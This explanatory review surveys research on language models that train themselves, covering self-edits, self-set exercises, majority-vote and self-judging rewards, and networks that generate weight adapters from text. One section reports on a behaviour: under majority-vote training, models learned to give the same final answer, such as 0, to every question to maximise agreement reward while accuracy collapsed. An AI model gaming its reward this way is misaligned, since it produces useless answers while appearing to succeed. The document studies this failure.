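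When the model chooses its own training settings, it can pick ones that damage it, a risk that fixed settings avoid. The 4.4% at the start of the archive run came from a template with a learning rate of 0.0015 and 15 passes over the data, and Cheong and colleagues blame these settings for severely degrading the model. In training, two templates with an even higher learning rate failed and entered the archive as the new worst examples, and later proposals avoided the mistake. The prompt also advised the model to stay close to the settings of the best templates. By the third round, all five templates in a batch had identical settings, so in practice the model had stopped choosing them.

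The templates' wording also converged. The average similarity between templates in the same round, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to the outer loop. All 50 passages share the same five templates, so a template that is only slightly better than the others can rank in the top two for most passages. It then makes up much of the training set, and the model learns to generate it again. The researchers suggest rewarding novelty explicitly.

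### A partial replication

The two fixed instructions also partly test SEAL's findings, and only one of the two results agrees with them. With the list of implications, four rounds of outer training added 7.1 points, close to the 7.3 that SEAL gained in two rounds. With rewriting, four rounds lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, whereas SEAL gained 6.2. Cheong and colleagues changed several things at once, so the reversal doesn't refute SEAL. They used a different model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and kept SEAL's settings without retuning them. They trained on two winners per passage instead of one, marked the answers with a different model (Claude Haiku 4.5), and left out the passage. Their accuracy tables also omit the unmodified Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear whether the scores below 30% were improvements.

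The researchers suggest that the decline may have occurred because selection favours short, safe rewrites until they omit too much. A long paraphrase preserves more facts but has more chances to get one subtly wrong. The rewrites became shorter from round to round, while the lists of implications became longer. The shorter rewrites fit this explanation, but the researchers observed length and accuracy changing together and didn't vary length on its own.

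Adding the original passage might have prevented the decline by giving the model an accurate text to train on alongside its own. If so, the passage would explain part of SEAL's gains, even though training on it alone added only 0.8 points. Running the same model with and without the passage would show how much it contributes, but Cheong and colleagues ran only the version without it.

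## Can a model set its own exercises and grade its own answers?

SEAL's outer loop runs only where people have supplied questions with known answers. Other systems work without the answers, and some without the questions too. Their reward can come from a program outside the model that checks each answer. Otherwise it has to come from the model's own outputs, either through a vote among its answers or a score that it writes itself.

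### Exercises that a program can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to invent programming exercises and to solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program reverses a list and drops the first element, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 1]. In one type of exercise, the model gets the program and the input and must predict the output. In another, it gets the program and the output and must find an input, and any list that produces [2, 1] is correct. In a third, it gets several inputs and outputs with a short description and must write the program, which Python then tests on further pairs. An exercise enters training only if its program runs without error, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice.

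The model also earns a reward for proposing exercises of suitable difficulty. If s is the share of its own attempts that succeed, the reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

An exercise therefore gets a reward of 0 if the model never or always solves it, and 0.5 if the model solves it half the time. The formula gives the highest rewards to exercises that the model rarely solves (one success in ten attempts gives 0.9), although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Unlike SEAL's reward, this one can be computed without a fine-tuning run. It uses the solve rate as a proxy for whether training on the exercise improves the model, without measuring the improvement directly.

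The researchers tested the trained model on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialized in programming, improved its overall average from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model with the same starting point, trained on 22,000 curated coding examples, averaged 44.3. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its exercises were about code.

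Zhao and colleagues also report that their model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of this size, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated mathematics examples. However, that earlier model started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero started from the same model, it gained 3.2 points in coding and 10.9 in mathematics, for an average of about 46.8. Self-set exercises therefore came close to human ones here but did not clearly beat them. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human mathematics questions. Such differences between model families are one reason to ask how much of a gain comes from abilities the model already had.

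People still chose the programming language, the three exercise formats and the validity checks. But within those limits, the model can't get a solver's reward by agreeing with itself, because Python checks whether the answer is right.

### Exercises without an answer key

Python can't run most questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the program and took the answers from the model as well. They start with two copies of a base model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The challenger's reward is

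r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the share of answers that match the label, less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. If five of the ten answers agree, r is 1 before the penalty; if all ten agree, it is 0.

R-Zero's rule resembles Absolute Zero's with a different peak, but its p measures how much the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. If the solver gets a question wrong every time, Absolute Zero's proposer earns no reward, while R-Zero's challenger can earn the full reward if five of the ten answers share the same mistake.

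After training the challenger, the researchers have it write 8,000 questions, and they keep those where three to seven of the ten answers agree. They then train the solver to match the labels, and the cycle repeats. The solver learns through GRPO, which compares answers to the same question, so it learns nothing from a question when every answer earns the same reward.

To measure the effect of training the challenger, the researchers also trained solvers on questions from an untrained challenger. The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

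| Solver's training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| Questions from an untrained challenger | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Questions from a trained challenger (R-Zero) | 49.9 | 53.7 |

Training the challenger accounts for about two thirds of the smaller model's gain and one third of the larger one's. The paper's abstract gives the smaller model's gain as 6.49 points, slightly less than the figure in its table. Human-labelled questions gave slightly better results, about 50.6 for the smaller model.

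The labels got worse as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79% were right after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. In a fourth round, the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy fell sharply. Wrong labels probably contributed, but they can't be the whole cause. In a separate check against Google's Gemini, a model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the larger model kept improving until 48.8% were right. The researchers suggest that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's existing biases.

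Much of the work in 2026 applies the proposer-solver design to new kinds of tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses it for agents that search for information, and *MM-Zero* (2026) uses it for questions about images, adding a third role that writes code to draw the images. Other papers change which exercises the solver gets. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), the challenger gets an extra reward when several versions of the solver disagree. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's uncertainty reward but uses a diagnosis of the solver to guide what the challenger writes.

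Pu, Weng and colleagues argue in *Survive or Collapse* that researchers have treated instability too much as a problem of reward design, and that stability also depends on the gate that controls which proposed exercises enter training. R-Zero's results fit that view. When Huang and colleagues removed the three-to-seven filter and left the rewards unchanged, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

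### Voting on questions that people wrote

A vote can also supply labels for existing questions. In *TTRL*, short for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without its answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers, and the most common one became the label. The researchers then trained the model on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

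The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about four problems to twelve. The model was tested on the same 30 problems it had trained on, though it never saw the answers. The researchers also found gains when they tested each trained model on the other benchmarks. But when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained and tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

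At the start, the vote gave the right answer for only 37% of the AIME questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 12 and ten attempts give 5, 5, 8, 9, 12, 20, 31, 40, 44 and 50. The vote picks 5, so the two 5s are wrongly rewarded and the 12 wrongly gets 0. The other seven attempts are wrong and get 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct.

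The researchers cite this accuracy as a reason TTRL works, but it makes the method look better than it is. The three incorrect rewards in the example are those for the two 5s and the 12, so training makes the popular mistake more likely and the right answer less likely. A question with a wrong label can still teach the model something indirectly, such as to finish its working and state an answer. Some results suggest that the models needed to learn this. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, another benchmark, and 36.3% of the medium ones, which would be odd if mathematical skill were the main obstacle. On the easiest problems, training cut its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624 and raised its accuracy to 71.2%.

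Training on related tasks with a better source of reward may help a model more than training on the test questions with voting as the reward. *Learning on the Job* (2025) compares TTRL with a method that selects training tasks related to the test from an existing collection. Qwen3-8B did better on most benchmarks with the selected tasks than with TTRL, and it did best in mathematics when it trained on the selected tasks first and then used TTRL.

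### The model as judge

Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it can't choose between two good essays on the same topic. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model score its own responses instead. The model answers an instruction several times, then scores each answer when prompted to act as a judge. The researchers pair a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one and train the model on these pairs with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The updated model then writes and judges the next batch of responses.

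Yuan and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. The resulting model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard of responses to general instructions. A language model also grades the AlpacaEval responses, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that the two judges share. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became a better judge, which a fixed judge can't do. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods performed poorly in mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, and has the model judge each step of its working instead.

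Language models acting as judges tend to rate text from their own model, or from a close relative, above equally good text from elsewhere. For one simple kind of judge, this follows from the mathematics. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a judge that scores a response y to a prompt x by log π(y | x), the log-probability that the model itself gives it. Such a judge prefers whatever the model was already likely to write, and would mark down a better response in an unfamiliar style. If training fits these scores exactly, with the scaling constant set to 1, then

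π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x)²

Two possible responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to about 69% and 31% after one round, and to 84% and 16% after two. The better response becomes more likely only if it was already the more likely of the two.

In R-Zero, where labels come from voting, Huang and colleagues also tested a single model as both challenger and solver. Only 63.4% of its labels were right after the first round, against 71.0% with separate models, and its accuracy declined from then on. They attribute this to overconfidence when the same model sets and answers the questions. The result doesn't measure how a judge treats other models' text, since it covers only a model's answers to its own questions. *J-Zero* (2026) addresses the problem by training the judge along with the other roles, but the judge still needs something to correct it when all the roles share an error.

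### Learning beyond one's own judgement

Zweiger and colleagues objected that methods in which a model grades its own answers can't improve the model beyond its current ability to evaluate them. If the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, its reward contains no information about which are right, even with more training.

The usual argument for self-grading is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A model that multiplies reliably but factors badly could learn to factor better from its own checks.

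That reply suits Absolute Zero, which runs its checks in Python, better than it suits voting. Voting adds more attempts at solving the problem without checking any of them, and its advantage is statistical. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%, a vote among 64 answers will almost always be right, and training can make the model as reliable on one attempt as it was on 64. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one particular mistake 40%, the vote will usually pick the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right.

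The proof treats each question alone. In practice, learning from one question changes the answers to others, so the vote can improve. TTRL's results are mixed on how much this matters. On AIME 2024, the final accuracy was 40.2%, and the initial majority vote was already right on 37% of questions, so most of the gain could come from giving the original majority answer more consistently. On AMC, an easier competition set, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote, which consistency alone can't produce.

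### Rising reward, falling accuracy

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training for longer and on more questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, with 32 answers per question, and tested it on three other competition sets. For comparison, they trained the same model with the true answers.

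At first, majority-vote training improved the model about as fast as training with true answers. It roughly doubled the original model's accuracy, reached 75% of the final performance of training with true answers, and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Then the reward jumped, the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from the original model's, and accuracy on the test problems collapsed. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

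The optimization had worked correctly. The reward is for agreement among a model's answers, so identical answers get the highest score. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained by vote on science questions. On one question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel, the model's working reaches the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but its final answer to both is 0. All its attempts end in 0, so each earns the full reward.

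Shafayat and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained on the 30 AIME problems alone. They suspect that the model soon settles on one answer per question, after which every attempt earns the same reward and learning stops. With thousands of varied questions, training keeps pushing the model's attempts to agree, and giving the same answer to every question is an easy way to achieve that. TTRL's success on small test sets is therefore weak evidence that voting would remain stable in a long training run on a large collection of questions.

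They tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with true answers for just 1% of the questions.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the questions. This delayed the collapse through three passes over the data, even when they chose the questions by the size of the majority and used no true answers.
- They took all the labels from the original model before training began. Training became much more stable and did about as well as with labels that the current model kept updating.

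That last result fits poorly with Zuo and colleagues' explanation that TTRL works because its labels improve along with the model. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, updating the labels brought little benefit and made collapse possible.

Later methods are designed to detect wrong majority answers or to rely less on the majority. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased versions of the questions. On three Qwen models, its voting accuracy stayed stable, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the full distribution of answers and penalizes overconfident answers and questions with little agreement. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the size of the majority for each question and how often the most common answer changes, and intervenes when the correct answer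 seems at risk of disappearing.

All of these signals still come from the model's own answers, so they can miss a mistake that the model makes confidently and in every phrasing. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an external tool to check the answers before the vote is decided, so a wrong answer can lose even when it is the most common. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about when a vote can safely replace such checks.

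## Can a network output the weight change itself?

SEAL and the self-set exercises use gradient descent to turn text into a weight change. A weight generator, or hypernetwork, replaces the many gradient steps with one forward pass. It takes a document or a task description and outputs the weights of a LoRA adapter, which is added to a frozen language model.

Each update is therefore fast. CLIK, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (October 2026), turns a 2,048-token document into an adapter in 0.43 seconds, whereas fine-tuning and testing a model on one SEAL self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. Most of the computation goes into training the generator beforehand, which took 39,100 GPU-hours for CLIK.

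### From a text to an adapter

Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, use a simple design. A transformer reads the text and averages its token vectors into a single vector h. For every weight matrix that the adapter will change, the generator has two linear heads, W_A and W_B, which compute the adapter's two thin matrices:

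A = tanh(W_A h), reshaped to r × n_in

B = tanh(W_B h), reshaped to n_out × r

The weight change is then

ΔW = (α/r) · c · BA

where r is the rank, and α and c are constants that set the size of the change. The tanh function keeps every entry of A and B between −1 and 1. Dhankhar and colleagues use r = 4, α = 8 and c = 0.01. Each entry of BA is a sum of four products, and the constants multiply it by 0.02, so no single weight can change by more than 0.08.

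The heads are the largest part of the network. A linear head needs one weight for every pair of input and output numbers. For a matrix of width 4096, a rank-4 factor A has 4 × 4096 = 16,384 entries. If h also has 4096 numbers, W_A needs 16,384 × 4096 weights, or about 67 million, and W_B needs the same number. Changing just one such matrix in each of 32 layers would take 64 heads with 4.3 billion weights in total, and most adapters change several matrices per layer.

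Dhankhar and colleagues used much shorter vectors, but the heads still contained nearly all of the generator's weights. Deepening its transformer from 1 layer to 16 added only 1.9% more weights. Their widest generator had about 2.5 billion weights and produced adapters for a model with 1.5 billion.

Other designs share heads between layers. Text-to-LoRA uses one small network for the whole adapter, and learned vectors specify which layer and matrix it is generating. *MoEGen* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and generates A one row at a time. Its head has about 4,000 weights, and B is an ordinary trained matrix that stays the same for every input. Each row also needs its own learned code, and together these codes add about 131,000 numbers for a matrix of width 4096, which is still far below 67 million.

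### Training the generator

Researchers can train the generator by imitation, fine-tuning a separate adapter for each of many texts and then training the generator to reproduce these adapters. This requires a large collection of adapters, and different factors can give the same update. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. A generator could therefore produce the right update and still get a poor score for using different factors. Comparing the products avoids that problem, but two quite different updates may also teach a model the same text.

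A generator can instead learn from how the adapted model behaves. Given a text c, a question q and an answer y, Dhankhar and colleagues minimize

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; W + ΔW(c))

The model receives the question but not the text, so any information it needs from the text must come through ΔW. The gradient passes back through the frozen model into the generator, and only the generator's weights change. This resembles the outer loop in Finn and colleagues' method, except that a network's output replaces the inner gradient step.

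Zhong and colleagues use context distillation, in which two copies of the same frozen model process the same answer. The teacher has the text in its prompt, while the student has only the question and the generated adapter. Training brings the student's next-token probabilities qₜ close to the teacher's pₜ:

L = (τ²/N) Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

Here N is the number of answer tokens, and τ is a temperature that flattens both distributions. The student learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible token, which is more information than the answer alone provides. It also learns the teacher's mistakes, so this objective trains the student to read the text only as well as the teacher does.

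The frozen model also wrote CLIK's training questions and answers, five pairs for each web passage. Its text thus helped train the network that changes its weights, although people chose the passages and designed the procedure.

### From MEND to CLIK

An earlier method, MEND (Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), still computes the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each new fact, then uses a trained hypernetwork to transform it into a better update. This is similar to the learned optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues, but applied to editing facts. A successor, PropMEND, trains the transformation so that the model can also answer questions that depend on the new fact. Dhankhar and colleagues cite evidence that such methods become unstable beyond roughly 1,000 facts.

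Later generators start from text and need no gradient when they are in use:

| System | Input | How it produces the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-LoRA | Task description | One shared network writes the parts for each layer and matrix |
| Generative Adapter | Document or other context | Separate generators for each layer read the language model's internal activations |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Document | A network compresses the activations into a short set of vectors and writes each layer's part independently |
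| SHINE | Document | Extra "memory" tokens collect information from the text, and a transformer turns their activations directly into adapter entries |
| CLIK | Document | A transformer divides the adapter into equal blocks, which exchange information within and across layers |

Zhong and colleagues compared the four document-based systems on one frozen model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the same training passages. Each system produced an adapter of the same shape, with 21.2 million numbers. The F1 column below averages scores on six question-answering datasets. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, with penalties for both missing and extra words. The other columns give percent accuracy on tests that the model can't pass from prior knowledge.

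| What the model has | Average F1 | Invented facts | Both versions of an altered passage | Passage that contradicts a known fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Generative Adapter | 12.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 44.9 | 22.8 | 37.9 |
| SHINE | 21.2 | 54.6 | 34.9 | 39.0 |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 67.4 | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| Text in the prompt | 50.4 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 84.7 |

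Doc-to-LoRA scored 44.9% on invented facts, which shows that the adapter carries information from the document. Its F1 is lower than that of the model with no text at all because the adapted model wrote too much, although the instruction asked for only the answer. On ROPES, one of the six datasets, its answers contained 90.3% of the reference words, but only 8.0% of the words it wrote were in the reference.

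The altered-passage test uses two copies of a passage that differ in one made-up name or date. The model must answer the same question correctly with each copy's adapter. CLIK passes more than half the time, so its adapters can store specific details as well as the general topic. But it loses about a third of the invented facts, while a model with the text in its prompt loses fewer than one in ten.

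This ranking comes from the developers of CLIK, who retrained the rival systems, and the published versions can do much better. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores on SQuAD of 66.8 for Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 for SHINE. In Zhong and colleagues' runs, the order was reversed, with Doc-to-LoRA at 29.6 and SHINE at 35.2. The published generators produce weights for different base models, and Doc-to-LoRA's original training data included SQuAD, which would have taught it to give the short answers that score well on F1. Neither set of results is enough to establish which system is best.

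Zhong and colleagues attribute CLIK's lead to its architecture, and their experiments partly support this. When they removed the exchange of information between blocks and kept the number of weights about the same, average F1 fell from 30.0 to 11.4. When they enlarged Doc-to-LoRA to CLIK's size, its average barely changed. However, CLIK also used more training compute. A half-size CLIK and an enlarged SHINE each took roughly 23,600 GPU-hours to train, and SHINE scored higher, 25.3 to 23.7.

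### Is an adapter better than keeping the text?

The main comparison in *Encode Once, Answer Many* doesn't include an adapter fine-tuned on each document, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a generator gives up for its speed. It does include several strong baselines that keep the text.

A model that rereads a 2,048-token document for each question takes about 185 milliseconds before it starts to answer. CLIK takes 427 milliseconds to produce the adapter and then 3.5 per question, so it is faster overall than rereading from the third question on. But a model can read the document once and store the intermediate results, called the key-value cache. That takes 182 milliseconds at first and then 3.7 per question, with no loss of accuracy.

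CLIK's advantage over the cache is that its adapter uses less memory, 40.5 mebibytes instead of 288. This matters to a provider serving many users with different documents. When handling 32 requests at once, each with a different document, the model generated about 60% more text per second with adapters than with full caches.

Compression can also save memory. SnapKV, which keeps only the most useful parts of the cache, needs 36 mebibytes and reaches an average F1 of 39.4, compared with 30.0 for CLIK. However, it must repeat this selection for each new question, which takes about 186 milliseconds. LLMLingua-2 shortens the text to a quarter of its length, scores 32.9, and takes 46 milliseconds per question. CLIK therefore makes most sense when many questions concern the same document, memory is scarce, and some errors are acceptable.

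### Do generators improve with size?

In July 2026, Dhankhar and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of how generators scale. They built questions from Wikidata5M, a database of about 22 million facts such as "the capital of Germany is Berlin". A question could require chaining together up to four facts. The generator usually received four facts, one relevant to the question and three chosen at random, and wrote an adapter for a model from the Qwen2.5 family.

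They fitted the loss L to a power law, L = a·xᵇ, where x is the quantity they varied. The more negative b is, the faster the loss falls as x grows. For the generator's width, b was −0.096, so doubling the width cuts the loss by about 6% (2⁻⁰·⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 0.94). The exponent for depth was similar (−0.088). The size of the model receiving the adapter had a larger effect, with b at −0.226, or about 14% less loss per doubling.

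Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that extra compute is better used on the receiving model than on the generator. However, a larger receiving model needs a larger adapter, and the generator grew from about 0.3 to 2.8 billion weights in the same runs. The exponent of −0.226 therefore measures the effect of enlarging the receiving model and the generator together.

They also compared generators with ordinary fine-tuning as the receiving model grew:

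| Exponent for loss | Generator | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject areas | −0.226 | −0.250 | −0.249 |
| New subject areas | −0.184 | −0.151 | −0.183 |
| New areas, reworded questions | −0.107 | −0.083 | −0.069 |
| New areas, multiple choice | −0.171 | −0.119 | −0.101 |

Fine-tuning improves slightly faster on familiar subjects, while the generator improves faster on new ones, especially when the questions change form. An exponent describes only the rate of improvement, so a method that improves faster may still have the higher loss at every size tested. The results for full fine-tuning also cover only four model sizes, up to 7 billion weights.

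A more basic problem with the comparison is that the generator may have received the relevant fact during testing. Dhankhar and colleagues state that they test every method without access to the collection of facts, but they also describe the generator's adapters as conditioned on facts at inference time. If the generator did receive the fact, it had information that the fine-tuned models lacked, and its advantage on new subjects would be unsurprising. A fairer comparison would give a fine-tuned model the same fact in its prompt.

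### Combining adapters

A system that makes one adapter per document soon has thousands of them, and answering some questions requires several documents. Yang and colleagues examined whether generated adapters can be combined and found that they differ from fine-tuned ones in a way that makes combining them difficult.

They made adapters for 500 SQuAD passages and compared the weight changes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Fine-tuned adapters for different passages were almost unrelated, with average cosines from 0.001 to 0.025. The average was 0.144 for adapters generated by Doc-to-LoRA and 0.888 for those generated by SHINE. Generated adapters were also much larger. SHINE's weight changes had an average norm, or overall size, of 209, compared with 6 to 9 for adapters fine-tuned on the same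 model.

SHINE's adapters therefore consist mostly of a change common to all documents, plus a smaller part specific to each. Zhong and colleagues found something similar in CLIK. In one version, they generated only one factor in each layer, for one of the three matrices that CLIK adapts there, and trained the other factors once to be shared by all documents. This cut the numbers generated per document from 21.2 million to 1.47 million, but average F1 fell only from 30.0 to 26.4. The common part may prepare the model to answer from its weights without the document in its context, though neither experiment tests this directly.

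This similarity explains why adding adapters together fails. If ten changes of equal size have pairwise cosines of 0.888, their sum is √(10 + 90 × 0.888) ≈ 9.5 times as large as one change. The sum of ten unrelated changes would be only about 3.2 times as large. When Yang and colleagues summed five SHINE adapters, F1 on SQuAD dropped to zero. Averaging the five keeps the part they share at its normal size but reduces each document's own part to a fifth.

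The proposed solution, Latent Merger, combines the documents before the generator produces any weights. It averages the generator's internal vectors for the documents and adds a learned correction, and the generator then generates one adapter from the result. The table gives F1 on SQuAD for the two published generators.

| Documents in one adapter | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 66.8 | 56.8 |
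| 2 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 29.8 | about 40 |
| 10 | 21.0 | 30 to 32 |

(Yang and colleagues report SHINE's scores for five and ten documents twice, with slightly different values.) Latent Merger mostly did better than summing or averaging adapters, but one combined adapter for ten documents still loses a large share of the accuracy of separate adapters.

Updating an adapter with new text is no easier. Zhong and colleagues tried giving CLIK its previous adapter along with the latest turn of a conversation, so that it wouldn't have to process everything again. F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. CLIK had learned to generate weights from text but not to interpret them as input, and the same update can be written as many different pairs of factors. When they gave it the document and the whole conversation again at every turn, F1 was 47.9. In practice, the text still has to be kept so that each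 new adapter can be generated from it.

### Skills and feedback for agents

Agents often use written instructions, called skills, that describe how to do a type of task. *LatentSkill* (2026) trains a generator to turn these instructions into adapters, so the agent doesn't have to process the same text at every step. The generator uses SHINE's architecture. It was trained first to reconstruct and complete about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, then to produce adapters that make a frozen Qwen3-8B imitate successful runs by OpenAI's o3.

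They tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean tomato in the microwave. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, skill in the prompt | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Fine-tuned adapter for each skill | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7 | 47.8 |
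| SHINE | 59.3 | 61.2 |
| LatentSkill | 74.3 | 69.4 |

Here, unlike in the document tests, a generated adapter beats having the text in the prompt. The adapter had an advantage because its generator learned from o3's runs, while the model that only read the skill did not. Full fine-tuning used the same runs and still did much worse. There were only 237 ALFWorld runs across five skills, so each fine-tuned adapter had little data, whereas a generator can apply what it learns from one skill to the others. The lead over SHINE probably comes from the 171,000 skill documents, since the architecture is the same. The researchers gave the agent the correct skill for each task, so they didn't test whether it could choose one.

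In November 2026, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, used a generator to help an agent learn from its failures. The name stands for verbally supervised fine-tuning. The agent tries a task, and if it fails, a supervisor reads the record of the attempt. The supervisor is a language model, either a stronger one or the agent itself. It writes a reflection on what went wrong and a more general piece of advice. The generator turns this feedback, the recent feedback before it, and the agent's standing instructions into a new adapter, and the agent tries again, up to ten times in all. On attempt t, each adapted matrix is

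Wₜ = W + αBₜAₜ

The original W stays in the formula because each new adapter replaces the last one. Earlier feedback carries over only as text, in a queue that the generator rereads.

To train the generator, Wen and colleagues collected successful attempts by an agent that had the feedback in its prompt. They removed the feedback from the prompt and trained the generator to write adapters that led the agent to take the same actions. They started from a published Doc-to-LoRA generator, which had a success rate near zero on these tasks before this training. Training a generator to store facts from a document evidently doesn't prepare it to change how an agent acts.

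The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. Reflexion is an existing method that puts the feedback in the agent's prompt and also allows ten attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent, one attempt | 57.2 | 18.8 |
| Reflexion | 78.8 | 30.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then Reflexion | 83.1 | not reported |
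| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (GiGPO) | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| vSFT, one attempt | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| vSFT, up to ten attempts | 92.7 | 49.0 |

Wen and colleagues emphasize the 13.9-point lead over Reflexion on ALFWorld. The lead shrinks to 9.6 points against fine-tuning followed by Reflexion, which is a better comparison because it also trains on task data. With one attempt, vSFT is well behind reinforcement learning, but Wen and colleagues report that vSFT keeps its advantage with retries when the reinforcement-learning agents get the same number. All the results with retries depend on a simulator that signals whether the agent has succeeded, and a real shop or household may not provide that signal.

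The adapters can also help with tasks other than the one that prompted them. Wen and colleagues merged the adapters from one set of tasks into a single adapter and tested it on another set from the same simulator, where the agent did substantially better than vSFT's first attempts. General advice about how to act may survive merging better than a document's individual facts, since much of it applies to many tasks.

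### Who chooses the update?

In all of these systems, a separate network generates the weight change, so the language model doesn't choose the numbers. The separate network's training determines how a given text becomes a weight change. Whoever supplies the text has some control over the result, much as with a prompt. With CLIK and LatentSkill, the text normally comes from a person, or from software that picks a document or skill.

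vSFT gives the model the largest part when the agent is its own supervisor, because the feedback it writes then determines how the next adapter differs from the last. On WebShop, this arrangement reached 49.0%. With a generator trained in the same way, eleven other supervisors reached between 50.4% and 56.0%, so a small model's feedback on its own failures was almost as useful as that of much larger models. The remaining decisions were not the agent's. The simulator judged success, and a fixed rule triggered an update after every failure and replaced the old adapter without testing the new one first.

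Generated updates are also much harder to inspect than self-edits. A person can read SEAL's list of implications before training and delete a false line, though the text doesn't show everything that training on it will do. Nobody can check 21.2 million adapter entries that way. The input text is still readable, but it doesn't show which parts the generator kept. CLIK's adapters fail on about a third of invented facts, and the only practical way to find out which ones is to test the adapted model.

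*LatentSkill* treats this opacity partly as a benefit, because a company can use a proprietary procedure without exposing its text in the prompt. But the opacity also makes it harder for an outsider who receives only the adapter to find out what it is meant to do. Keeping the text and the exact version of the generator would let an auditor reproduce the adapter and confirm that it came from that text, because the generator always produces the same adapter from the same text. This check would detect a substituted adapter, but not a generator that had learned to add something that isn't in the text.

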